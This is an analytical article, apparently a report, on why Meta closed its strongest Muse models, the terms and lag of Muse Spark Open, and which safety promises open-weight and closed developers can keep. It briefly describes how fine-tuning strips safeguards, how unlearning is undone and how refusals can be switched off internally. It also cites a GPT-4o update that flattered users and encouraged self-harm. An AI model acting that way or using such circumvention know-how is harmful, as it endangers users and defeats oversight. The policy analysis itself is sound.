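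So Meta has given away the expensive foundation of a model it still sells, but held back the later post-training that made 1.3 better than 1.2. A developer with enough data and computing power could try to close that gap with Meta's published tools, which support both further training on examples and reinforcement learning.

The one deliberate difference between the open version and the closed 1.2 is that Meta trained the open version further to resist misuse when it runs without the guardrails of Meta's own services. Lambert estimates that this lowered its score on Artificial Analysis's index by about one point, a small drop. Fine-tuning can still undo this extra training.

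### The Muse Model License

Muse Spark Open comes under a new licence with what Meta calls "limited commercial terms". Developers may adapt the model or build it into a product for free. But a company that sells access to the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over a 12-month period.

Riley describes the limit this way, but Lambert describes it as $20 million *per month*, counted across the company's entire business. A hosting company with revenue of $50 million a year would need Meta's permission under Riley's description but not under Lambert's. Riley's description is more specific, and *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (Aleinikov, 2026) also applies the limit to companies that sell the model as a service.

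The new clause applies to much smaller companies than the 700-million-user limit in the Llama licences, but only when they rent out Muse Spark Open as a cloud service. Meta entered that business in July with the Meta Model API and now competes with them.

Other terms resemble those in Llama's licence. Products must display "Built with Muse Spark Open", and Meta prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses. Lambert adds that the conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers may safely use them to train another model. He expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. He may well be right about small developers, but a large company's lawyers are unlikely to rely on lenient enforcement.

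Muse Spark Open is therefore open-weight but not open source, for the same reasons as Llama.

### How far the open models trail

Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August and its open version on 15 October, 71 days later. It had published the weights of each Llama model on the day the model launched.

Muse Spark 1.2 is the only closed Muse model that Meta has later opened, so it is the only one whose lag between closed and open release can be measured. Meta never released the original Muse Spark or version 1.1 as downloads. The first open Muse flagship came out 190 days after the family first appeared. By 5 December, Muse Spark 1.3 had been closed for 94 days, longer than 1.2 was.

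Muse Spark Open was also further behind when it was released than the 71 days suggest, because Muse Spark 1.3 had already been on sale for six weeks and the stronger Wonder models for three days.

The gap in ability is harder to measure. The best common measure is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a range of benchmarks into one score, but the company revises it often and its scale changes. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 57 in September (Cross, 2026, *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*) and 44 in Aleinikov's comparison a month later, although its weights had been public since July. Subtracting Muse Spark Open's October score of 39 from Muse Spark 1.3's September score of 62 would therefore greatly exaggerate the difference.

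A fairer comparison uses version 5 of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 27 October. It counts knowledge work, coding, science and general questions equally, and most of it uses private tests that developers can't train for. The best models with released weights scored 32. Muse Spark Open had been released twelve days earlier, so it scored at most 32.

The closed Muse Spark 1.3 scored 37, according to Meta figures cited in *Muse Ember* (2026), from the software directory TrustList. Muse Wonder Full, also closed, cannot have scored above 50, because five models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. If Wonder Full is at least as good as Spark 1.3, Meta's best closed model led its best open one by at least 5 points in late October, and possibly by 18 or more. The lead was probably towards the upper end, since Lambert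 considers the Wonder models similar to Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Muse Ember, Meta's smallest closed model, scored 36 on the same index, according to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), published 25 days after the release of Muse Spark Open. That put Ember at least 4 points ahead of Spark Open, Meta's largest open model. Meta's *Muse Ember 1.1* (2026) reports that Ember's successor reached 41 in December. A developer who wants the best results from Meta, even among its low-priced models, now has to send data to a server running a closed model.

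### Muse Spark Open and its Chinese rivals

Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable *US* open-weight model, and the evidence supports that. In Meta's own tests, it scored 61.8 on JobBench, a benchmark for AI agents. Two other American models, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 31.1 and 27.2. Lambert agrees that Muse Spark Open leads the American models "by quite some margin".

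The strongest open models come from China, though. Aleinikov, a cloud engineer, compared Muse Spark Open with GLM 5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai, and Kimi K3, using Artificial Analysis's measurements from before version 5:

| | Muse Spark Open | GLM 5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index score | 39 | 45 | 44 |
| Cost per task | $0.84 | $2.01 | $2.00 |
| Output tokens per second | 102 | 67 | 43 |

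Muse Spark Open is less capable than either rival but costs less than half as much to use. Its price per token is almost the same as GLM 5.3's, but it is cheaper to use because it needs about half as many tokens to finish a task.

The ranking also depends on the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, Kimi K3 scored 85 and Muse Spark Open scored 76.4. GLM 5.3 also beat Muse Spark Open. But Muse Spark Open came first on MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can work out which of 220 software tools a job requires. These scores are from Meta, which ran all the models in its own harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and carries out its commands. Z.ai and Moonshot report higher Terminal-Bench scores for their models than Meta does, so Meta's table may understate those models' lead in coding.

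GLM 5.3 also has a less restrictive licence. Aleinikov describes it as practically unrestricted for any company with less than $10 billion in revenue, while Kimi K3 has a $20 million threshold similar to Meta's.

*刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese technology news report, raises the question in its headline of whether America's strongest open model would rank only seventh in China. It lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46 and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash at 41, both ahead of Meta, which is tied with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 39. Moonshot was also about to extend its lead with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that the model scored 46 on version 5 of the index and that the company planned to release its full weights by 4 November.

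Being behind may hurt Muse Spark Open less than these scores suggest. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and performance, and he considers this one good enough to benefit. Still, Meta's position has slipped since July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B ranked second among all models, open or closed, on its release. Muse Spark Open was not a frontier model when it came out, and on version 5 of the index it was at least 26 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

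### Closed, delayed or decided case by case?

"Closed" no longer describes Meta accurately. After a short delay, Meta let people download an 816-billion-weight model, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not allow with their current flagship models.

"Open after a delay" describes Muse Spark 1.2 but not the rest of the table. Within days of that model's launch, Wang announced that Meta planned to open it, and Meta did so in about ten weeks. If Meta did this with every model, its policy would resemble the old one with a short head start for paying customers, but a single release can't establish a pattern. Meta has not opened the first two versions of Muse Spark, has now held 1.3 back for longer than 1.2, and has set no general timetable for opening its models.

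Size alone doesn't determine which models Meta opens. It keeps the small Muse Ember closed but lets anyone download Muse Spark Open, which is huge.

Meta seems to decide case by case which models to open, and has so far always kept its most capable model closed. Opening Muse Spark 1.3 would strengthen the evidence that Meta releases weights after a regular delay, especially if Muse Wonder followed. Until then, developers have no sound basis for planning around the release of any particular Muse model's weights.

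## Why did Meta close its strongest models?

Meta probably closed its strongest models mainly for commercial reasons. After Llama 4 disappointed, Zuckerberg rebuilt the company's AI team at enormous cost, and several of the people he hired favoured a proprietary model. Safety concerns may have mattered too, but they explain less of what Meta has done since. This conclusion is tentative because most accounts of the company's internal discussions come from unnamed sources.

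Meta made its clearest on-the-record statement on 15 October 2026, the day it released Muse Spark Open. Wang said the company would generally not open-source its most powerful models "because of both safety and capabilities", according to *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026). He may have meant that the models' capabilities made them too valuable to give away, or that those capabilities made them more dangerous. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) gives the reasons as security and performance, which does not settle which he meant.

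### Llama 4 and the new team

In a September 2026 interview, Zuckerberg called the period after Llama 4 the scariest moment. He had thought Meta was on track, and the result was a big negative surprise, 龙 reports in *扎克伯格谈Muse*. He blamed himself for organising the work like that on Instagram's recommendation system instead of giving it to a small team.

Unnamed sources told CNBC that Llama 4's failure was a significant catalyst for Zuckerberg's turn away from open models. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the open approach lost momentum inside Meta after that release, according to The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*.

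The upheaval explains why Meta had nothing to publish for a year, but not why it withheld models that were ready. Sixteen months passed between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer, and in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would resume some open releases now that the new lab was "up and running". But the lab had finished a flagship model by April 2026, and Meta kept it closed. In October it did the same with Muse Wonder.

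Weak models should, if anything, have made it easier for Meta to keep releasing its models openly. Meta could give Llama away in 2024 partly because it was trying to catch up with competitors, and after Llama 4 it was further behind.

But Meta was now willing to spend far more on doing so, which made giving the results away harder to justify. Zuckerberg recalled on the podcast Cheeky Pint, in *Muse Wonder: Zuckerberg and Wang's $100B AI* (2026), that at the end of 2025 the company was about to commit $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone had seen the new models. He asked Wang whether he was sure it would work. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta's chief financial officer warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

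### Selling access

If Meta closed its models to make money, we would expect it to charge for the best ones, open others late, and limit how much competitors profit from the open versions. It has done all three, selling access to its models since July 2026, publishing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after 71 days, and requiring large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement under its licence. Lambert notes that other developers use similar clauses to get a share of the revenue when hosting companies resell their models.

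Zuckerberg's essay contains a commercial argument for the delay. He wrote that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, but that customers always want the most advanced model, so "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He was arguing that the government shouldn't slow down American releases, but the same reasoning gives a company a motive to hold its weights back for a couple of months, about as long as Meta held back Muse Spark 1.2. In 2024 he had played down the advantage that a company gave away by publishing a model.

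Meta also had a growing need for new income. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent $31.1 billion on servers, data centres and other capital, and had only $784 million in free cash flow (Meta, 2026). Advertising in its apps brought in $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion in revenue. On that quarter's earnings call, Zuckerberg described a "large enterprise opportunity" in selling model access, AI agents for businesses and perhaps computing power. Meta began selling access nine days after the quarter ended, so the results can't show whether that plan is working.

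Semafor doubted that the strategy made sense, arguing that Meta lacks the kind of business customers that Anthropic and OpenAI have and that its models were unlikely ever to catch up. The prediction about the models now looks too pessimistic, since Lambert considers Muse Wonder similar to leading models from OpenAI and Google. The doubt about customers is more serious, but Meta could still have closed its models in the hope of selling them, even if it was unlikely to succeed.

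Protecting its own products may be a more important commercial motive for Meta than selling access. Zuckerberg told investors that a significant portion of Meta's computing power would go to training, its core business and its own new products. One of those products is Muse, a personal AI agent launched in September 2026 that carries out tasks for its user around the clock. A competitor with the weights of Meta's best model would find it easier to build a similar agent, so Meta could gain from keeping the weights private even if few outside companies paid for access.

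The huge commitment that Zuckerberg described can't have prompted the new lab's leaders to discuss a closed model, because it came at the end of 2025, months after those discussions had started. This counts against one version of the money explanation, but Meta was already spending heavily when the discussions began. In October 2025, it expected capital expenditures of $70 billion to $72 billion for the year.

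European law is a less likely motive. The EU's AI Act exempts genuinely free and open models from some documentation requirements, and Constantin points out that this suits a company that opens its weaker models. But the most powerful models must meet every obligation whatever their licence, so the exemption gives Meta no reason to close them.

### DeepSeek and other rivals

Meta may also have wanted to stop helping its competitors. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. According to CNBC's unnamed sources, some people at Meta were upset that R1 incorporated pieces of Llama's architecture, and the episode reinforced the view that the company should overhaul its strategy. The Next Web (2026) wrote in April that competitors such as DeepSeek had taken advantage of Llama to develop their own models.

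This plausibly describes how some employees felt, but it's a weak reason for closing the weights. An architecture is a model's design, including how its layers of calculation fit together. Meta had described Llama 3's architecture in a public paper, so a competitor could copy it without downloading the model. To prevent that, Meta would have to publish less of its research. Closing the weights stops competitors from building directly on the trained model, but not from copying its design.

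Meta has borrowed from others too. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that the team behind Avocado used several outside models in training, including Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Zuckerberg has since defended the practice in general. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, quotes him as wanting to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

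Publishing an 816-billion-weight model that Chinese competitors can download would be strange if fear of them still guided Meta's decisions. Kitson reports that Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and regards foreign adoption as a good thing. He may be relaxed about it because Chinese companies had already published stronger models and so had little to gain from this one. Meta might feel differently about Muse Wonder. Frustration over DeepSeek could therefore have influenced the 2025 debate, and could still be a reason to withhold the best model without being a reason to stop all open releases.

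### Safety

Zuckerberg wrote in a 2025 memo that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. If those concerns led Meta to close its models, we would expect it to withhold the dangerous ones and publish the rest. Its current practice looks roughly like that. It keeps Muse Wonder closed but lets people download the weaker Muse Spark Open.

But Muse Spark Open is also much more capable than any Llama model, so Meta evidently did not decide in 2025 that anything better than Llama was too dangerous to publish. The memo is consistent with this, since it was about superintelligence and set no limit for models short of that.

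The sequence of Meta's decisions is harder to explain by safety concerns. When Zuckerberg announced on 10 August 2026 that Meta would open Muse Spark 1.2, it was the company's most advanced model on the market, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026). *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September, Meta would not say whether it would also open version 1.3. Wang stated the general rule against opening the strongest models only in October, six months after Meta had closed its first Muse flagship. If Meta had thought its April flagship too dangerous to publish, it would hardly have planned in August to publish a stronger successor, unless its safeguards had improved.

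Safety concerns may have contributed to the decision. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because it was releasing the weights, and said the model met its safety framework's thresholds for release. But Meta has also kept the original Muse Spark and version 1.1 closed, although they are older and presumably less dangerous. It probably just saw little point in publishing outdated models.

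The best case for the safety explanation depends on what people could already download. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 came out before Muse Spark Open and were more capable. A criminal who wanted a powerful open model already had better options, so Meta's release added little danger. Muse Wonder is stronger than any open model, so publishing it could add much more danger. On this view, Meta is right to judge each model against the alternatives, and its decision to release Muse Spark Open but not Muse Wonder is sensible.

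But a company that cared only about money would draw the line in much the same place, because it can charge much for a model only if no competitor gives away one as good. So we can't tell from the pattern of releases which motive mattered more. A better test would be a case where safety and profit called for different decisions, such as a model that Meta could have sold but withheld entirely because of its test results.

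### The argument of "The Future is for Everyone"

In the August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg treated the concentration of AI as a greater danger than its spread. He told the journalist Alex Heath that people needed to hear an alternative to the common Silicon Valley belief that AI this powerful is too dangerous to spread widely.

Because people disagree about values, he wrote, a single superintelligence would have to favour some people's interests over others', and no amount of technical work could make it benevolent towards everyone. He argued that safety has to come from a balance of power, in which many systems serve different people and keep one another in check. He compared this to a court case, where someone with the only superintelligent lawyer could win without deserving to, but trials would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

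Zuckerberg accepted that releasing capable models carries risks. But he said "the most dangerous scenario" was for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, whatever safety reasons they gave. Such a lab might end up with a system that no other system was strong enough to check.

He applied the same idea to crime, repeating his 2024 argument that defenders such as governments will have more computing power than attackers, and adding that they will sometimes have better models. He pointed to Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models, which used open models to repair its systems after a security incident. In a later interview with Heath, which 华尔街见闻's *扎克伯格谈Muse* published in Chinese, he added that the company had been unable to use some closed models for the repairs. He also proposed that AI developers give the government early versions of new models during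 training, so that it can fix weaknesses in critical systems before the public gets access to the models.

He was less confident about biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that few precedents show how large the risk is, though criminals have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He wanted governments to control the physical materials and speed up the approval of new treatments. He thought Meta and others should adjust their strategy if harmful examples began to appear.

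### Whether the essay contradicts the memo

The memo's warning about opening models is compatible with the essay's warning about withholding them if people can use a model without having its weights. In the essay, Zuckerberg promised everyone free or affordable access to superintelligence but promised to open only "some" models. He told Heath in September that a for-profit company could keep some of its advanced technology to itself.

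Zuckerberg's criticism was also narrower than it first appears. In The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, he objected to labs that train more advanced models and do not release them at all. Meta sells access to Muse Wonder, so by this standard it isn't keeping the model for itself. Constantin goes too far in describing Zuckerberg's remark as close to the opposite of the policy that Wang announced five weeks later.

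But Zuckerberg's argument supports giving people more than paid access. A customer who uses Muse Wonder depends on Meta, which can change the model, raise the price or close the account. If safety comes from people's ability to check powerful institutions, they are better off with a copy of the model that the institution can't take away. Zuckerberg made that kind of case for open models in his 2024 letter. Meta's current policy is consistent with both the memo and the essay, but it gives individuals much less power than the essay seems to call for.

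### Critics of both positions

Developers had reason to object when Meta closed Muse Spark in April, because many had built projects on Llama. *Life After Llama* called the change a significant loss for them. Meta partly addressed this loss by publishing weights again in August and October.

PBS contrasted the essay with the position of OpenAI and Anthropic, which consider such powerful models too dangerous to open. Zuckerberg replies that restricting them leaves a few companies in control, which is itself dangerous. He is right about that danger, but it doesn't follow that open weights are safe. His answer on biological weapons, which is to wait for harmful examples, is the weakest part of the essay. Waiting makes some sense with a closed model, because the developer can restrict it the same day. With published weights, Meta could change its policy for the next model, but people would still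 have the old one.

Zuckerberg's point about computing power also weakens the rest of his argument. If governments can defend themselves by running the same model for longer than criminals can, large companies can outdo individuals in the same way. He wants a balance of power that favours individuals, but giving everyone the same model would not produce one, especially since he plans to let people pay for extra computing power.

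The problem is greatest with AI that improves itself. Zuckerberg conceded that such a system, running on a fraction of the world's computing power, might become more powerful than everyone else combined. He proposed that Meta and other companies build enough computing capacity to devote most of it to people's own goals, which would make safety depend on a handful of large companies keeping that commitment.

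Nolan questioned Zuckerberg's motives rather than his reasoning. She suggested that Meta might be trying to regain momentum, reassure investors and give users and the government a reason to support it. Those motives are likely, but they don't make Zuckerberg's argument wrong, and he had been making a version of it since 2024.

### Who wrote the memo

The 2025 memo is weaker evidence of a safety motive than it looks. Wang said in a podcast interview that he, Friedman and other colleagues helped write it, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese translation, *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026). CNBC reported that same summer that leaders of the new lab favoured a more powerful proprietary model. So the warning about open source came partly from a group that was already considering a closed model.

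They may have favoured a closed model because they thought open ones were unsafe, or they may have had other reasons and cited safety because it was the easiest one to give in public. CNBC's sources later pointed to Llama 4 and DeepSeek to explain the change of strategy.

Meta's public statements don't help much in deciding between these possibilities. On the October 2025 earnings call, Meta (2025) still described its approach as "advancing open source AI", less than two months before reports that its next flagship might be closed. Only internal records, such as test results or notes from the July 2025 discussions, could show how much safety counted in the decision.

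## Which safety promises can be broken only by a company that keeps the weights?

Keeping the weights of its strongest models gave Meta control that it never had over Llama. A developer with that control can promise to monitor how people use a model, ban those who misuse it, fix its safeguards for everyone, withdraw it, and protect it from theft. An open-weight developer can no longer do most of this once it publishes the weights, so in practice only a company that keeps them can break such promises.

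A developer can keep or break promises about testing, reporting and holding back dangerous models whether or not it later releases the weights, because these promises mostly have to be met while it still has sole control of them.

### Before release

OpenAI sells access to most of its models, but in August 2025 it published the weights of two, called gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it tested the larger one under its usual safety framework. The model did not reach the level OpenAI calls "High" in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. OpenAI could have skipped these tests or hidden the results as easily as with a closed model.

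OpenAI also ran a harsher test, in which its researchers acted as attackers and fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They trained one version, which could browse the web, on tasks related to creating biological threats, and another to solve hacking challenges. Even then, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" level.

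On a test of practical biological knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Other open models already performed about as well as gpt-oss-120b, which made its release easier to defend.

An open-weight developer therefore has to do more to keep a promise to test. A closed developer can test a model with its refusals and filters in place, because that is how customers will use it. An open-weight developer also has to find out what the model can do once someone has removed those safeguards. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines did this with its Inkling models. The company trained versions that complied with harmful requests, then measured how much help they gave with weapons and hacking. It also gave four outside organisations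 early access.

An open-weight developer also has to guard its weights until it publishes them. Someone who steals them before testing is finished gets a model that nobody has cleared for release. A company could promise to prevent such a theft and then fail through carelessness, even if it planned to publish the same weights a month later.

### The decision to release

Either kind of developer can promise to hold back a model that exceeds a risk threshold. Meta did so in February 2025, when it was still publishing its best models. But the same promise requires more caution from an open-weight developer. Suppose a model can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen but usually refuses, and a separate filter catches nearly every answer that slips through. A closed developer might reasonably judge the remaining risk acceptable. An open-weight developer could not rely on either safeguard, so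 it might have to hold back the same model.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint guide from Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They argue that an ability that is tolerable in a closed model can be too dangerous in an open one, because every kind of user gets it at once. Most people could not remove a large model's safeguards, but a skilled team could do it and post the result for everyone else.

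An open-weight developer that breaks this promise also can't undo the mistake by taking the model offline.

### After release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that outsiders found flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights were downloaded more than three million times a month. OpenAI acknowledged in the gpt-oss model card that attackers could retrain the models and that it would be unable to add safeguards or revoke access.

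An open-weight developer that also sells access to its model can monitor its own customers and ban them, but a banned customer can download the model and keep using it. As with Llama, fixes reach only the people who install them. Guarding the weights against theft no longer makes sense when anyone can download them.

An open-weight developer can write "we will withdraw this model if it proves dangerous" in a policy, but readers should consider that promise misleading from the start rather than an additional safeguard.

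Any developer can still report serious incidents and revise its published risk findings when new evidence appears. It can therefore break a promise to do either for as long as it says the promise applies.

### Inside the company

AI developers use their own models for work such as writing code and running experiments. They can promise to monitor that use, limit which employees have access, and tell the authorities about risks they find. A company that publishes its weights can still make and break these promises, because it still controls its own computers. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control (people losing the ability to direct or stop an AI system) out of their guide because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

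Promises about internal use may still matter more at a closed company. If it uses its best model privately for a year, outsiders have no chance that year to discover what the model does.

A closed developer can make, keep and break every promise in the table below. The last three columns give the answers for an open-weight developer, and "no" under "Make it?" means the developer could not honestly make the promise.

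| Falls due | Promise | Make it? | Keep it? | Break it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Run safety tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Before release | Publish the results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Before release | Guard the weights until launch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Release decision | Hold back a model above a risk threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes, irreversibly |
| After release | Watch for misuse and ban abusers | Only on its own service | Only on its own service | Only on its own service |
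| After release | Repair safeguards for every user | No | No | No |
| After release | Withdraw the model | No | No | No |
| After release | Guard the weights against theft | No | No | No |
| After release | Report incidents and update risk findings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal use | Monitor the company's own use | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### One model, closed and then open

Suppose a company launches a model called Heron on 1 January, sells access to it for a year, and publishes the weights on 31 December.

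Before launch, testers find that Heron is good enough at hacking to exceed the company's risk threshold. They judge the remaining risk acceptable with refusals and filters in place, and the company starts selling access. In March, the company catches a customer using Heron to write ransomware and bans the account. In June, researchers find a prompt that gets past the refusals, so the company retrains Heron, and every customer has the repaired version the next day.

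In September, the company lets customers fine-tune Heron on its servers. This is riskier than ordinary access, because fine-tuning can weaken Heron's refusals. But the company still holds the weights, and Thinking Machines points out that such a provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access.

Then the company has to decide whether to publish Heron's weights. Its testers remove the safeguards and find that Heron is as good at hacking as it was in January, but by now people can download other models that hack equally well. Whether the company may publish depends on how it worded its promise. Publishing would break a promise to hold back any model above a fixed level of ability, but not a promise to hold back only models that add substantially to the risk from those already available.

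The second wording is easier to keep but protects people less. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each one looks acceptable by itself. Every developer could truthfully say that its model was only slightly more dangerous than the last.

If the company chose the second wording, these are its promises over the year:

- Before 1 January: test Heron, publish the results, guard the weights, and hold the model back if the residual risk is too high
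- From 1 January: watch for misuse, ban abusers, repair the safeguards, withdraw Heron if necessary, guard the weights, and keep the risk report up to date
- Just before 31 December: test Heron without its safeguards, update the report, and hold back the weights if publishing them would add too much risk
- After 31 December: keep the report up to date, and watch for misuse on the company's own service if it continues

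Promises about how the company uses Heron internally apply throughout.

When the company publishes Heron's weights on 31 December, it permanently loses the ability to withdraw the model, repair it for everyone, protect its weights, or keep a banned customer away from it. The ransomware writer from March can download a copy that day. If researchers find another way past the refusals in February, the company can train a new version, but the old one will still be in circulation. Publication does not excuse earlier failures. If the company saw the ransomware in March and ignored it, it had already broken its promise before it released the weights.

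Real developers have followed similar paths. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3, then opened access more widely, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai helped write this account, so it isn't independent. Meta sold access to Muse Spark 1.2 for about ten weeks before publishing its weights.

### What an open-weight developer can still promise

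Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the only safeguards it can count on are those built into the weights, and these are weak. Researchers measure their strength partly by how many steps of fine-tuning (small adjustments to the weights) they withstand. Inventors of new defences often report that their defences withstand thousands of hostile training examples. But Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

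Unlearning is meant to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge, but it often only hides it. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have undone leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

A more durable approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, but also discarded many harmless documents. The resulting model had little knowledge of biological threats, but it could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper. Filtering proved ineffective in gpt-oss. It may work better for specialised biology than for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

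In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* called technical safeguards for open-weight models "immature", and the later research does not overturn this judgement. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) still urges open-weight developers to build safeguards into their models, but concedes that the methods are at an early stage.

With such methods, no developer can honestly promise that nobody will misuse its open model. It could promise something narrower, such as that the model will still fail a particular biology test after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on a named dataset. Anyone with the weights, the data and enough computing power could test that claim. This would be more useful than a general assurance of safety, though it would cover only one kind of attack.

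A developer can also promise to keep searching public sites for altered copies of its model and to ask the sites to remove dangerous ones. It can keep that promise, but it cannot guarantee that it will find every dangerous copy. Researchers have developed hidden markers, called watermarks, that identify a copy, and ways to work out from a model's weights which other model it came from. Attackers can defeat both with some effort. Hosting sites also struggle to find every model that breaks their rules.

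A developer would keep more control by publishing only part of a model. Users would run some of the layers on their own machines and the developer would run the rest, so it could still cut people off. However, Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily rebuild the missing part if it is small. If it is large, users depend on the developer's servers much as they do with a closed model.

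### Do closed developers have more promises to break?

A closed developer can make nearly every safety promise that an open-weight developer can, as well as promises about controlling a model after release. It also has more occasions to break its promises, because a promise to watch for misuse can be broken on any day the service is running, while a promise to run tests applies at each release.

Closed developers could make these promises, but they may not have. A company that never promised to monitor its customers cannot break that promise, however careless it is. A vague commitment to "take misuse seriously" can't be tested, so it hardly adds to the number of promises a company can break.

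Open-weight developers also leave out many safety promises they could make. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happened when someone tampered with the model. Six developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, and none mentioned releasing a model in stages. Some may have taken these precautions without reporting them. Practice has also changed since then. Z.ai, one of these developers, released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026.

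The main objection to the claim is that open and closed developers can take on the same duties before release. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for instance, requires a risk report for every frontier release, open or closed. Open weights make it easier to detect when a developer breaks these shared promises. A researcher who has the weights can rerun the published tests, remove the model's refusals and study its internal calculations. As Thinking Machines notes, researchers who studied these calculations found that they could switch off a model's refusals by altering a single pattern in them. With a closed model, outsiders can usually only send requests and read the answers, and the company may change the model between tests.

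Access to the weights lets people find out what a model can do, but not what the developer did before releasing it. If a company falsely claimed to have spent six weeks testing for biological risks, nobody could tell from the weights. Checking a very large model also takes expensive hardware and specialist skills.

Outsiders can check some of the promises that only closed developers can make. A researcher can retry an old attack to see whether a company has repaired a safeguard, and customers will notice if it withdraws a model. Monitoring is harder to judge. A tester could misuse an account and wait for a ban, but the result would be weak evidence of how the company monitors millions of other accounts.

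Promises about security and internal use are the hardest to check from outside. If a company neglects its security and nobody steals the weights, outsiders will probably never find out. Even a theft may go unnoticed if the thief uses the model quietly. Employees or auditors could reveal such failures, but only if they have enough access and are free to speak.

A closed developer can therefore break more promises than an open-weight one and still have fewer *known* breaches, and any comparison between companies has to allow for this. A short list of breakable promises isn't evidence of safety either. For example, a promise to withdraw a dangerous model is missing from an open-weight developer's list only because the developer can't withdraw a model after releasing its weights.

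## What has Meta promised about its closed models?

Meta has promised to test its frontier models for catastrophic risks, release them only if safeguards reduce those risks enough, and publish a report on each release. Most of these promises date from April 2026, when Meta launched Muse Spark, and most also apply to its open models. The promises are loose enough to be hard to break, because many have no deadline and Meta itself judges whether its safeguards are good enough.

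### Three names for the framework

Meta published its first safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025, when it was still giving away its best models. The second version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, is dated 7 April 2026. The next day, Meta launched Muse Spark and announced the new framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), describing it as "significantly updated and more rigorous". Meta said the same standards would apply to open models, closed models and models available through an API.

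Meta also dropped a sentence saying that it intended to keep releasing models openly. The sentence appeared in the transparency section of version 1.1 of the first framework. The same section of version 2 still lists the benefits of sharing weights but doesn't include that intention. Removing the sentence broke no testable promise, but it is telling that Meta did so just before launching a closed flagship.

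Meta used a third framework name on 15 October 2026, when it wrote that it had evaluated Muse Spark Open under its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" and that the model met the thresholds for release. The announcement gives neither the framework's date nor its thresholds, and refers readers to a separate post on responsible development. The name suggests a successor to version 2, though the announcement doesn't describe it as one.

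The date of the change matters because a company can't break a promise it has already publicly withdrawn. Muse Spark clearly falls under version 2, since Meta said at the launch that its safety process followed that document. For a model released in the autumn, the promises that apply could depend on when the new framework took effect and which of the old promises it kept. In version 2, Meta promised to publish a justification with each update and record the change in a log, so it owes the public a justification if the October framework is an update.

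### The three risk thresholds

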